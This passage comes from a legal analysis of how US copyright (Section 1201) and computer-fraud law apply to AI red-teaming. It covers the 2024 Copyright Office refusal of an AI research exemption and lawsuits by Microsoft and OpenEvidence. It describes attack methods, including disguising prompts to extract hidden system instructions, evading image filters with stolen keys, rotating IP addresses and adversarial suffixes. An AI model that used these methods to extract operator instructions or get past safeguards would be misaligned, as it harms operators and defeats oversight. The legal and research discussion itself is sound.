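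Obtaining a model's hidden instructions is the hardest of these cases. The instructions are probably a copyrighted work, and their author may well have authorized the safeguard, because operators often tell the model to keep them secret. The dispute would be over whether the safeguard is the kind of measure the law protects and whether the red-teamer circumvented it. If the only protection is a sentence asking the model not to reveal the text, she can argue that it is like a sign on a lawn, which anyone can walk past. The operator can answer that the model refused her until she found the right wording. She can reply that rewording a question disables nothing. She probably has the better argument, but confidence in that is low, and it would be lower still if she had defeated a separate program that scanned answers for leaked instructions.

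*Chamberlain* would not necessarily protect her either. A transcript of the hidden instructions is a copy of them, so her case is much more closely connected to copyright than one about a garage door opener.

Signing up again after a ban involves an account check, which may control the use of copyrighted software. Whether signing up again circumvents that check is uncertain, because the sign-up page gives the user a new, valid password. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a New York trial court held that using a valid password without permission was not circumvention, since the defendant had gone through the lock in the intended way. A California trial court rejected the distinction between unauthorized password use and circumvention in *Actuate v. IBM* (2010).

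A banned user who only enters a different email address therefore has a reasonable defense in New York and a weaker one in California. If she also uses a false identity document or disguises her location to get past a system designed to recognize her, her conduct looks more like SerpApi's. For most banned red-teamers, the CFAA is still the greater risk, because a clear ban counts directly against them there, while under Section 1201 it is only evidence that they lacked authority.

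### Publishing a jailbreak tool

A red-teamer who never attacks anyone's model can still violate the trafficking ban by giving others the means to do it. Releasing a program for free does not protect her, because the statute covers offering it to the public or providing it. The person who runs the program can also be liable. Engelmayer held that Perplexity might be a direct circumventor because it allegedly set the parameters and made the queries itself using SerpApi's service.

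However, the ban covers only tools for getting past measures that control access to a copyrighted work or, under Section 1201(b), protect a copyright owner's rights. A program that searches for prompts to make a model write phishing emails probably falls outside the ban for the same reason that using the program does. A program is riskier if it is advertised for extracting hidden instructions, defeats identity checks, or disguises bulk queries.

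How a red-teamer describes her tool matters because marketing it for circumvention can be enough for liability under the statute if the tool works against a protected measure. A general testing program that also measures accuracy and bias has other obvious purposes, and its documentation should make them clear. Promoting a program as a way to "steal any chatbot's secret prompt" gives a plaintiff evidence that it was marketed for circumvention.

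An academic paper that explains why a jailbreak works is legally safer than a working program, though the First Amendment does not fully protect software. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the appeal from the DVD decision, the Second Circuit upheld an order barring a hacker magazine's website from posting the decryption program or linking to it. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), the D.C. Circuit rejected a broad First Amendment challenge to Section 1201 brought by a security researcher and others.

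Park and Albert are somewhat more encouraging about publishing code in general. They write that the First Amendment protects it in many circumstances, such as when the code illustrates a security flaw, and that prosecution is unlikely when a tool has many realistic uses. They advise researchers to report flaws so that companies can fix them, to limit demonstration code so that it has little use in large-scale crime, and to keep records of why they built a tool. For a jailbreak tool, that could mean releasing the test results and a few prompts that no longer work, and giving the full program only to the provider and to other researchers who need it. Sharing the program privately is still "providing" it under the statute, but doing so reduces the harm a plaintiff can show and makes it less plausible that the author built the program for abuse.

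## The 2024 request to exempt AI trustworthiness research, and its outcome

A researcher who fears that Section 1201 forbids her work can ask the government for an exemption. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular classes of works from the ban on circumventing access controls. The statute includes this "fail-safe" mechanism, as a House committee called it, because the committee worried that the section would stop people from making lawful uses of copyrighted works. One request in 2023 sought an exemption for research on bias in AI. In October 2024, the Copyright Office recommended refusing it, mainly because it did not think the research involved circumvention.

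### How the triennial rulemaking works

The Register of Copyrights runs the proceeding, known as the triennial rulemaking. She sorts petitions into classes, takes written comments from supporters and opponents, and holds hearings. She must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on those subjects. She then makes a recommendation to the Librarian, who decides.

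The first proceeding, in 2000, produced two exemptions. By 2024 there were more than two dozen, for purposes including repairing farm vehicles, captioning films for students with disabilities and using unofficial materials in 3D printers. Each lasts three years. Since 2018 the Office has used a shorter procedure to renew existing exemptions unless opponents raise a substantial objection.

An exemption covers only the act of circumventing an access control. It doesn't permit anyone to distribute circumvention tools, and it doesn't excuse a breach of contract or a violation of the CFAA. Even if the request had been granted in full, the AI researchers would therefore still have faced most of their legal risks.

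The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which contains the Register's recommendations in the ninth proceeding, sets out what a petitioner must prove. The class must include at least some copyrighted works. The proposed uses must be likely to be noninfringing, and there is no "rule of doubt" in favor of uses that might be. The ban on circumvention must cause the petitioner's difficulty, rather than market conditions or a contract. The ban must also be harming users already or be more likely than not to harm them within three years, and the evidence must be "real, tangible, and concrete". In judging harm, the Register weighs several factors, including the effects on scholarship and research and on the market for the works.

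Because of the causation requirement, AI researchers seeking an exemption have to argue that Section 1201 probably forbids what they do, and if the petition fails, that argument stays in the public record. Opponents have little reason to correct them, because a copyright owner gains nothing by conceding that a technical barrier has no legal protection. NTIA's letter to the Register, *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), describes this as a recurring problem in which neither side necessarily wants to explore the difference between a legally protected access control and a technical obstacle.

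### Weiss's petition and the people who expanded it

Petitions for the ninth proceeding were due by late August 2023. Jonathan Weiss asked for permission to circumvent access controls on copyrighted generative AI models, solely to research biases. He proposed no wording for the regulation and did not take part in the hearing. In October 2023 the Office listed his request as Proposed Class 4, titled "Computer Programs—Generative AI Research".

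HackerOne, OpenPolicy, the Hacking Policy Council (which campaigns for legal protection of security research) and a group of academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford supported the petition and made most of the arguments for it. They wanted the exemption to cover research on harmful outputs generally, including discrimination, sexual imagery and copyright infringement, and Weiss agreed. They also wanted it to apply to AI systems that do not generate content. They first called this "alignment" research, then changed the term to "trustworthiness" because the academics considered it more common and broader.

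The supporters said researchers had to get past account requirements, rate limits and "algorithmic safeguards", which included filters and trained refusals. They worried that the existing exemption for security research would not cover, for example, a study of racial discrimination.

No AI developer opposed the petition under its own name. The opponents were ACT, a trade association for app developers; the two organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and a coalition of film, music, video game and news publishers. The disc organizations objected that manufacturers were adding AI to disc players and televisions, so a broad exemption for AI systems might let people break the protection on films. ACT and the coalition thought AI was too new for a copyright proceeding to settle such questions.

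The opponents' more damaging objection was that the supporters had not explained which control protected which copyrighted work, or how a researcher would circumvent the control. The disc organizations and the coalition argued that the obstacle to the research was the providers' terms of use, which the Librarian cannot waive.

### The hearing and the Justice Department's letter

The Office held the Class 4 hearing by video on April 17, 2024. Harley Geiger, speaking for the Hacking Policy Council, described a researcher who loses her account while testing a system for discrimination. She signs up again with a new username and password, and perhaps a new email address, credit card and IP address. Geiger argued that signing up again circumvented the suspension, and that the exemption was needed to remove her liability under Section 1201. Steven Englund, speaking for the publishers' coalition,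 replied that if fear of breaking a service's terms was stopping projects, an exemption would not help, because the Office could not protect researchers from contract claims.

Two days before the hearing, the Justice Department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section, which federal prosecutors must consult before bringing CFAA charges, wrote to the Office in support of the research. In the passages NTIA quotes, the department compared research into harmful AI outputs with the computer security research that protects public networks. It thought the existing exemption covered many kinds of research on the security and integrity of AI models, but might not cover research outside "security". It recommended clarifying that exemption for AI and considering how best to protect research into bias and other harmful outputs. Senator Mark Warner also wrote in support in May.

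In August, the Hacking Policy Council and the academics wrote to the Office again, asking it to say explicitly if it did not consider the barriers they had described to be protected measures. The Office largely granted this fallback request.

### What the Register narrowed and what she accepted

Register Shira Perlmutter issued her recommendation on October 18, 2024. She first narrowed the class to computer programs that are components of hosted generative AI systems, where the circumvention is for good-faith trustworthiness research. The supporters had cited studies of hosted services such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. They had also cited work on downloadable models such as Meta's Llama 2, but gave no example of Section 1201 hindering that work.

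The supporters had also made a drafting mistake. They had copied a condition from the existing security-research exemption that required researchers to own the device or have permission from the computer's owner or operator. On a hosted service, this would have limited the exemption to people who already had the provider's permission and so did not need an exemption. The Register therefore considered research without permission, which the supporters seemed to have meant.

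She accepted that copyright probably protects some of the programs around a model, such as the user interface and the software that filters messages or tracks usage, but she found little evidence of which works a researcher actually accesses. It was unsettled whether copyright protects a model at all, and customers of a hosted service might access only the programs between them and the model.

The Register was more favorable on infringement. She doubted that the research infringed any copyright, and thought that if it did, all four factors courts use to assess fair use would support the researchers. The petition failed on causation and harm.

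### Why the Office thought the techniques were not circumvention

A login system is a standard example of a protected access control, and the U.S. Copyright Office agreed that hacking one could violate Section 1201. But the exemption's supporters described people who used valid credentials, either by opening a new account after a ban or by borrowing a colleague's. Most trial courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the owner has not authorized the use. The Register agreed but added that she was not approving of the conduct.

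The decisions she cited include *iSpot.tv v. Teyfukova* (2023), in which a federal trial court in California held that circumvention requires some manipulation of the technical measure, and that sharing a password is not enough. This somewhat weakens *Actuate v. IBM*, the older California decision that reached the opposite conclusion. A banned red-teamer in California therefore has recent support for this defense, though neither trial court's decision binds later judges.

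The Register gave two reasons why rate limits fall outside the section. First, the statutory definition covers measures that require a user to supply information or apply a process to gain access, while a rate limit requires the user not to send more requests. Second, the supporters had described automated backoff as one of their methods, which means waiting longer after each error message before trying again. That is closer to obeying the limit than to evading it, and OpenAI's documentation explained how to do it.

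Their other method was to rotate internet addresses so that queries seemed to come from different places. The Register thought this was probably not circumvention either, but called the evidence thin. She relied on *CouponCabin v. Savings.com* (2016), in which a company had blocked all traffic from certain cloud and internet providers. The court held that the block did not effectively control access, because the defendants could still reach the site through other providers.

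The Register divided algorithmic safeguards into external filters, hidden instructions that guide the model, and training that makes a model less likely to produce harmful text. She found that none of them requires a user to supply information or apply a process to gain access to the system or its outputs, since a nearly infinite variety of prompts will get through. She also noted that the line between permitted and forbidden prompts is unclear. In one study, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when not under attack.

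These points vary in strength. It does seem wrong to call something a lock if nobody has a key and almost everybody gets through. But a high failure rate shouldn't decide the question, because courts protect weak measures as well as strong ones. The Register also cited a moderation system that blocked 97–99% of harmful requests in a small test and only 2–5% of helpful ones. A provider with a system like that could argue that it controls access to forbidden outputs quite effectively. But the provider would still have to identify a copyrighted work among those outputs, and for most jailbreaks it couldn't.

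The Register doubted that a jailbreak would circumvent the safeguards even if they were access controls, because the system processes a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other prompt. In her view, the user avoids the safeguard's purpose without disabling or bypassing the technology itself. She considered adversarial suffixes, which look like random text, the closest example to traditional circumvention. But she was not persuaded that they bypass a model's training any more than clever wording does, or an innocent prompt that happens to produce forbidden output.

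The academics had also mentioned fine-tuning, which is further training of a model on data the customer supplies. They cited a study in which fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training, sometimes even when the researchers had not meant it to. The Register thought that a safeguard customers could weaken by accident was unlikely to qualify as an effective access control.

### Accounts as the cause of the harm

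The Register also concluded that the difficulties came from the providers' control of their own services. A provider can suspend an account, refuse to sell more usage, change a model during a study or stop showing some of its outputs. It could do all of this even if Section 1201 did not exist, and an exemption would not prevent this.

Some of the supporters' own evidence pointed the same way. In a study called *Masterkey*, researchers tested jailbreaks on several chatbots but left Ernie, from the Chinese company Baidu, out of their main experiment, partly because repeated attempts led to suspension. They did not say they had considered getting round the suspension and rejected the idea for legal reasons. They reported no trouble testing OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots.

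Gary Marcus and Reid Southen wrote about image generators reproducing other people's work. Midjourney banned Southen twice after he reported his first results. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees. It also added a warning about legal action to its terms, but the Register found no evidence that it had threatened him with a Section 1201 claim.

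The academics had written that the "risk of losing account access by itself may dissuade researchers" from this work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a paper by several of them, acknowledged that legal protection would not prevent suspensions. It named Section 1201 as a legal risk but gave no example of a project abandoned because of it. Because the Register doubted that a Section 1201 claim would succeed, she wanted something more concrete than a general statement that researchers were afraid, though she did not insist on a lawsuit or a lawyer's letter.

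She added that an exemption might do harm, because it could imply that anyone outside its terms was breaking the law. For example, if the Librarian had exempted jailbreaks for research into harmful outputs, a journalist who used the same prompt as a researcher but for a different purpose might look like a violator, even though Section 1201 had probably never applied to the journalist or the researcher.

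The Librarian adopted the whole recommendation, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The new rules took effect on October 28, 2024, without an exemption for AI trustworthiness research.

### Where NTIA disagreed

A month earlier, NTIA had recommended granting the exemption, although it agreed with the Register about accounts and rate limits. It argued that if opening a new account after a suspension were circumvention, an ordinary disagreement between a website and a user could become a Section 1201 dispute, and possibly a criminal one. It also reasoned that a rate limit takes effect only after the user has reached the software.

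The main disagreement was over jailbreaks. NTIA thought at least some jailbreaks are circumvention. It gave the example of a model trained not to reveal its hidden instructions. The instructions may be a copyrighted work, and the training keeps users from reading them. In NTIA's view, a researcher who gets them with a jailbreak prompt has circumvented a protected measure.

The Register answered only that jailbreak prompts "as described in the record" were unlikely to be circumvention. This doesn't really address NTIA's example. In the studies she had analyzed, researchers used jailbreaks to get forbidden text, such as malware, and she had treated hidden instructions as one of the safeguards, whereas NTIA was treating them as the work that a safeguard protects. She found that ordinary prompts give access to "the system or outputs", but that does not show that they give access to the instructions.

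NTIA also disagreed about whether Section 1201 was harming research. It accepted the researchers' statements that the law discouraged them, and cited an open letter in which more than 350 people warned that fear of account suspension and legal reprisal was holding back independent evaluation. It did not think the providers' contracts disproved this, because breaking a contract may have much milder consequences for a researcher than violating Section 1201. It noted that in 2021 the Register had accepted similar reasoning about security researchers who might break other laws.

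NTIA's reasoning is stronger than the Register's. A researcher can fear both suspension and a lawsuit, and removing the fear of a lawsuit would help somewhat even if the fear of suspension remained. But the Register had a fair point about the evidence, since nobody had named a project that Section 1201 stopped. Such examples are hard to collect, though, because people who give up on a study seldom publish anything about it.

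NTIA proposed wording that would have dropped the requirement to own the device or have permission. The Register called this a "dramatic expansion over past exemptions", which had covered works and devices that people acquired or accessed lawfully. An exemption for third-party servers would require her to consider abuse and the cost of the computing power that large experiments use. The concern about cost applies to bulk testing on free accounts, but much less to a subscriber who pays for every query.

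### How much of a win the refusal was

Researchers can read the refusal as a partial win. They asked the Office either to exempt their techniques or to say that Section 1201 did not cover them, and the Office said that it did not cover most of them. If the Office is right, researchers are in some ways better off than with an exemption, because they do not have to seek renewal every three years or prove good faith for those techniques.

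A court does not have to agree with the Office, however. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, even when an agency's interpretation is reasonable. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), they can still give an agency's view as much weight as its reasoning deserves. The Register devoted more than thirty pages to Class 4 and worked through the statutory definitions and earlier cases, so a judge would probably take her analysis seriously. But Congress set up the proceeding to grant exemptions, not to issue rulings on what circumvention means, and she repeatedly limited her conclusions to the evidence before her.

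Her view about new accounts should carry the most weight, since NTIA and most trial courts agree with it. The conclusion about jailbreaks that produce forbidden text is also fairly secure, although NTIA's disagreement and the doubtful argument about failure rates weaken it slightly.

Her view about rotating internet addresses has been harder to defend since 2026, when the judges in both SearchGuard cases accepted that disguising automated queries to get past Google's system could be circumvention. Although SearchGuard is more like a lock than a simple cap on the number of queries is, red-teamers who disguise their traffic to defeat a bot-detection system should not rely on one paragraph about a 2016 case.

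Researchers who extract hidden instructions also remain exposed, because the two agencies disagreed about this and the Register did not directly answer NTIA's example. Breaking into a login system clearly carries legal risk. NTIA's examples are guessing a password by trying many combinations and hacking a provider's server to restore a suspended account. The 2024 record did not cover programs that reserve a model's more dangerous abilities for approved customers, so researchers who get past such a check can take no reassurance from the refusal.

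The refusal helps people who distribute jailbreak programs even less, because the statute bars using any determination in the rulemaking as a defense to a trafficking claim. They could still cite the same court decisions to argue that there was nothing to circumvent.

Even if a judge rejected the Office's view, it might help a defendant in another way. A researcher who did only what the Register had described as outside Section 1201 would have a good argument that she did not break the law willfully and that she had no reason to know she was breaking it, which could reduce the damages she owed. But she would have no exemption to rely on.

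### The existing exemption for security research

In 2024 the Librarian did renew the exemption for good-faith security research, which lets people circumvent access controls on computer programs to research security flaws. The exemption defines that research almost as the Justice Department's CFAA charging policy does, but adds that the researcher must not handle the results in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.

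The exemption also requires the researcher to work on a device she has lawfully acquired, or on a computer whose owner or operator has authorized the research. Someone who buys a car with an AI assistant and breaks a digital lock on its software to look for a security flaw can meet this condition. Attacking a hosted model without the provider's permission does not meet it, because the computer belongs to the provider.

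The condition about ownership or permission is a bigger obstacle for most AI red-teamers than the words "security flaw", which have received more attention. As an alternative to a new exemption, NTIA suggested that the Office interpret "security flaw" to include at least some biased or harmful outputs. The Register declined. Nobody had petitioned to expand the security-research exemption, she was not convinced that the evidence would have supported an expansion, and the condition would have kept it from helping most of the researchers anyway.

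The exemption is not a defense under other laws, including the CFAA, but a researcher who breaks one of them does not automatically lose the exemption. Earlier versions required compliance with other laws. In 2021 the Register agreed with the Justice Department that this requirement exposed researchers to heavy Section 1201 liability for minor or accidental violations of unrelated rules.

### The tenth proceeding

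The Register had encouraged AI researchers to try again if they could show that Section 1201 was harming their work. The Copyright Office opened the next proceeding, the tenth, on June 9, 2026, with petitions due on August 24. On October 28 it published a notice of its plans. According to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions and has grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes.

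She intends to renew the security-research exemption. Renewal would keep it in its current form until October 2030, including the limits on its use for hosted models. Only the exemption for repairing medical devices drew strong enough opposition that the Office will reconsider it in full.

Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an investment newsletter article, reports that the ten classes came from 25 petitions. He names six of the classes, which concern captioning, disc playback, removing software that tracks what people watch on smart TVs, two kinds of video game use, and repair. None of the six is about AI research, but Gayed does not name the other four, so his account does not rule out a class on AI testing.

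He does quote one passage about AI from the notice. In it, the Office replied to the Association of American Publishers and confirmed that an existing exemption for text and data mining permits researchers to circumvent access controls to compile training data for AI models. The exemption covers researchers at nonprofit universities who are analyzing collections of books or films. It helps people who build models for scholarship, but it does not permit attacks on someone else's model.

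Supporters of the proposed exemptions must submit their legal arguments and evidence by December 7, 2026. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. Gayed reports that the Office plans public hearings for the spring. People can comment on the ten classes but can no longer petition for another. If none of the ten covers AI research, the next regular chance will be the eleventh proceeding, and any exemption from that would presumably take effect in October 2030.

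A stronger petition would need evidence that was missing in 2024, such as a provider's letter threatening a Section 1201 claim or a researcher's sworn account of a project she dropped because of the statute. Park and Thomas's interviews with researchers offer some support, but opponents could point out that the participants worried about contracts far more often than about the DMCA.

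## Lawsuits that treat attacks on AI systems as hacking

Two months after the Copyright Office refused to exempt AI research, Microsoft sued a group of people under both the CFAA and Section 1201 for getting past the safeguards on an AI image generator. In 2025 OpenEvidence, the medical chatbot company, filed three suits accusing competitors of trying to extract confidential information from its system. In all four cases the company objected both to how the defendants got into the service and to what they did once inside, so it takes care to tell which accusation supports which claim.

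### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

Microsoft filed its suit in federal court in the Eastern District of Virginia on December 19, 2024, against ten unidentified people, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures*. In February 2025, Microsoft identified four of them, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into people who created tools, people who adapted and supplied them, and people who used them.

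Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) gives the fullest account of the accusations. The target was the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft's business customers use OpenAI's models. In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was generating prohibited images with access keys belonging to its customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. It alleges that the group stole the keys and made thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft acknowledges in the complaint that it does not know exactly how the group got all the keys, but says in a public statement that members collected exposed credentials from public sources.

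The group allegedly used two programs. One, de3u, let people request images through a simple page without writing code. The other relayed those requests to Microsoft with the stolen keys attached and passed the images back.

Microsoft's service checks both requests and results with classifiers, and it sometimes rewords a request before making the image. According to the complaint, de3u tried to prevent the rewording and showed users when the service had rejected a request. Microsoft says these features, combined with the stolen access, let the group find ways around the filters. Many legitimate red-teaming tools also record which requests a filter rejects, so it matters to red-teamers how much of the case depends on this feature.

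### Stolen keys and bypassed filters

Microsoft made seven claims, and most of them depend on the keys.

| Claim | Main accusation | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA, section 1030(a)(5)(C) | Unauthorized access that caused damage and loss | Stolen keys |
| Section 1201(a)(1) | Circumventing controls on copyrighted Azure software | Mostly stolen keys, partly the filters |
| Section 1201(a)(2) | Supplying tools for circumvention | The complaint does not separate the two |
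| Lanham Act (trademark law) | Images carried hidden data naming Microsoft as their source | The images themselves |
| Racketeering | A pattern of wire fraud and fraud with access credentials | Mostly stolen keys |
| Trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property) | Unauthorized use that burdened Microsoft's computers | Stolen keys |
| Interference with contracts | Using up balances that customers had paid for | Stolen keys |

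In its CFAA claim, Microsoft alleges that the computers are closed to the general public and that users must identify themselves as licensed customers to get in. The claim mentions the filters only by incorporating the rest of the complaint. Microsoft gives full control over the filters only to customers it has approved, so it could have argued that unfiltered image generation was a separate area closed to ordinary customers. It did not make that argument under the CFAA, and did not need to, because the case involved stolen keys.

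The filters mattered little to this claim. Microsoft sued three users, who apparently live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, under the CFAA and Section 1201(a)(1) for allegedly using the group's tools to gain access, even though, as far as it could tell, they had made nothing that violated its terms. No defendant had bypassed the filters while using a valid account of his own.

Microsoft's CFAA claim has a weakness that a defendant might have exploited. It relies on a provision that requires damage as well as loss, but the harms Microsoft cited are costs, namely months of work by its staff and outside lawyers and the value of the services the group took. The claim does not identify a corrupted file or an interrupted service. Microsoft might reply that draining customers' balances impaired data or made the service less available to them, but the complaint does not develop that argument.

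The filters play a larger part in the Section 1201 claim. Microsoft identified the copyrighted works as its programming interfaces, the software behind them, and the filtering software itself, which it described as "a collection of creative models". It accused the group of getting past the key system by sending requests that imitated a customer's, and of getting past the filters, "gaining unlawful access to portions of Microsoft's Azure software" that would otherwise have been closed.

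The accusation about the key system is the stronger one, although most trial courts have held that using someone else's valid password is not circumvention. Microsoft also alleged that the group's software altered other identifying information in the requests, so that images went to the group's users instead of the customer who owned the key. A judge who thinks circumvention requires some manipulation of the technical measure could decide that this alteration qualifies.

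The accusation about the filters is harder to accept, at least when made against an ordinary subscriber, who already has a license to use the software. Microsoft did not face this difficulty because its defendants allegedly had no license.

Microsoft asked for statutory damages for at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million. It asked for the same amount again for trafficking.

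The trafficking claim should interest people who publish jailbreak tools. Microsoft sued Ricky Yuen, the defendant in Hong Kong, for trafficking and racketeering, but not under the CFAA or for circumventing its controls himself. It said his version of the relay was built for Google's cloud service. A person can therefore face a suit like this mainly for supplying software. But this software allegedly ran on stolen keys, unlike a testing program that asks each user for her own key.

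Microsoft did not claim breach of contract, even though its customer agreement forbids working around technical limitations. The defendants used other people's accounts, so they may never have agreed to those terms. By contrast, breach of contract is the easiest claim to bring against a subscriber who jailbreaks a model.

### The orders in the Microsoft case

According to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), the case went to Judge Michael Nachmanoff, and the court authorized Microsoft to seize a website that the group allegedly relied on. Microsoft says it obtained a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction. The filings were under seal when Microsoft seized the site, and they became public in January 2025.

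These orders are weak evidence about whether bypassing a filter is illegal. The group could not oppose a seizure it did not know about, and the stolen keys were enough to justify stopping the group. Public reports show no final judgment as of early December 2026.

Microsoft also said it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. It had identified two members, one in Illinois and one in Florida, but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the Illinois member for a similar reason but kept the right to refile them.

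None of the four named defendants appears to live in the United States. Microsoft argued that the Virginia court had jurisdiction over them partly because they used web addresses ending in .org and .net, which organizations in Reston, Virginia manage, and partly because the images passed through a server in the state. On that theory, a researcher abroad could be sued in Virginia without ever having been there, although collecting money from her might be difficult.

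### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

OpenEvidence's case against Pathway is closer to red-teaming, because the attack consisted of typing questions into a chatbot. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), filed in Massachusetts on February 26, describes two versions of the company's service. Members of the public can ask two questions a week, which are answered by a model trained on less data. Healthcare providers can ask unlimited questions and get the most powerful model, but to register they must enter a National Provider Identifier (NPI), a ten-digit number that the US government assigns to each provider.

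OpenEvidence alleges that Louis Mullie, Pathway's Montreal-based co-founder and chief medical officer, registered in September 2024 with the number of a real medical professional in Florida. On November 9 he allegedly sent dozens of prompts designed to reveal the chatbot's hidden instructions, several of them disguised as medical questions. One combined a question about a drug's side effects with a request for the system prompt. He also typed "Haha pwned!!", which OpenEvidence cited as proof of hostile intent.

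OpenEvidence sent Pathway a cease-and-desist letter on December 19, 2024, and says Pathway tried to access its system again afterwards. Under *Power Ventures*, that could be the most damaging allegation in the complaint. But the last attempt with a date in the complaint was also on December 19, so a court would have needed to know whether anyone at Pathway had read the letter by then. Pathway offered only a "voluntary pause" and called its prompts benign.

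The complaint alleged theft of trade secrets, violations of the CFAA and Section 1201, breach of contract, and unfair competition under Massachusetts law. OpenEvidence argued that its hidden instructions were trade secrets because they were valuable and it had taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. It did not know whether Pathway had obtained them, so it alleged this only "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for something they suspect but cannot yet show. It still asked the court to make Pathway hand over its source code and internal messages for inspection, and surrender any product derived from the secrets for destruction.

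In the CFAA claim, OpenEvidence cited the false registration to show that Pathway lacked authorization, and the prompts to show that Pathway then sought restricted information. It claimed more than $5,000 in harm, counting the cost of blocking Pathway's accounts and the loss of customers. In the Section 1201 claim, it likewise listed identity checks and passwords as protections, along with the chatbot's built-in refusals, and it included source code and the chatbot's answers among the copyrighted works. The answers were a poor choice because AI-written text usually has no copyright.

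### Pathway's defense

In its motion to dismiss, Pathway argued against the CFAA claim that OpenEvidence's site was open to the public, that Pathway had obtained nothing, and that the cost of blocking accounts does not count under the statute. Pathway also disputed OpenEvidence's version of events. It described a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot gave variations of "This question is outside the scope of OpenEvidence." It said Mullie had used his real name and email address and, as a Canadian doctor, had no NPI to enter. Pathway added that OpenEvidence's own technical lead had opened a Pathway account while falsely claiming to be a physician, and that companies in the field routinely test each other's products this way.

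OpenEvidence said the National Provider Identifier (NPI) belonged to a real person, while Pathway called it "inaccurate" and "non-valid". The difference matters because making up a number to fill in a form is less serious than impersonating someone. Even a real NPI is not much like a password, since the government publishes these numbers in a searchable directory. But OpenEvidence asked for it to identify licensed providers, so its registration check resembles the programs that give vetted testers a less restricted model.

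On trade secrets, Pathway argued that OpenEvidence had never said what was in its instructions, even under seal, and that some companies, including Anthropic, publish theirs. It also argued that the federal trade-secret statute does not cover failed attempts. That last argument was probably its best, because OpenEvidence's proof was a list of questions without the answers.

Pathway also cited the Copyright Office's 2024 recommendation in its defense against the Section 1201 claim. It told the court that the Office had found adversarial prompts technologically indistinguishable from ordinary ones, and therefore not circumvention. Pathway slightly overstated the finding, because the Register had not directly addressed NTIA's example of a user who extracts hidden instructions, which is what OpenEvidence accused Pathway of trying to do.

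To defend the log-in, Pathway cited *Power v. Connectweb*, a 2024 decision from the same federal district that took the majority view of valid passwords. It also relied on *Lexmark* to argue that Mullie could have typed the same prompts into the public version without an account. But the public version allowed only two questions a week, so dozens of prompts would have taken him months, and it used a different model, which weakens this argument.

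The judge never ruled on these arguments, because OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit in October 2025 without giving up the right to refile. Doximity, which runs an online platform for doctors, had announced in August that it was buying Pathway, and OpenEvidence was already suing Doximity. Bloomberg Law reported that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in the Doximity case.

### The suits against Doximity and Veracity Health

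OpenEvidence sued Doximity in Massachusetts in June 2025, accusing its executives and employees of posing as physicians, misusing National Provider Identifiers, and using prompts to extract confidential information. OpenEvidence's lead lawyer, Stephen Broome, called prompt injection one of the "most dangerous forms of cyberattack" on AI systems, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*. He also said that both trade-secret law and the CFAA protect underlying computer code. That conflates the two laws, because the CFAA covers access to computers and does not make code a protected secret.

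Doximity denied the accusations and, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*, asked the court to dismiss the case in September 2025, saying that OpenEvidence was trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition". By late November, OpenEvidence was facing accusations that it had used the courts to harass and defame its rivals.

The most detailed report of what followed is *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article based on Fierce Healthcare's coverage. OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claim but kept its claims under the CFAA and for breach of contract and unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at another's expense). In January 2026 Judge Richard Stearns allowed both sides' claims to go forward.

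Of all the developments in the four suits, this ruling helps AI companies most, because a CFAA claim that included prompt injection survived a motion to dismiss. But at that stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and the claim also included impersonation. The false credentials alone could have been enough for the claim to survive. The ruling therefore does not establish that extracting hidden instructions through one's own, honestly opened account is hacking.

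OpenEvidence and Doximity settled in October 2026, while they were still exchanging evidence, and asked the court to dismiss all claims permanently. At the time, OpenEvidence faced a deadline to hand over important messages. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, describes the dispute as dueling lawsuits with claims of corporate espionage and harassment.

OpenEvidence sued the third competitor, Veracity Health, in the Northern District of California. iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs Vera Health* says the suit, filed in June 2025, also named the company's co-founder, Taieb Bennani. OpenEvidence accused Veracity of breaking its terms of service to get into the product and take information from it. The parties told the court on October 31, 2025 that they had settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025),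 and the terms did not become public.

### Who the defendants were and how the cases ended

| Suit | Defendants | Outcome | Decision on bypassing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft v. Storm-2139 members | Alleged criminals | Injunction and website seizure; no final judgment in public reports | None reported |
| OpenEvidence v. Pathway | Competitor and its co-founder | OpenEvidence withdrew the suit, October 2025 | None |
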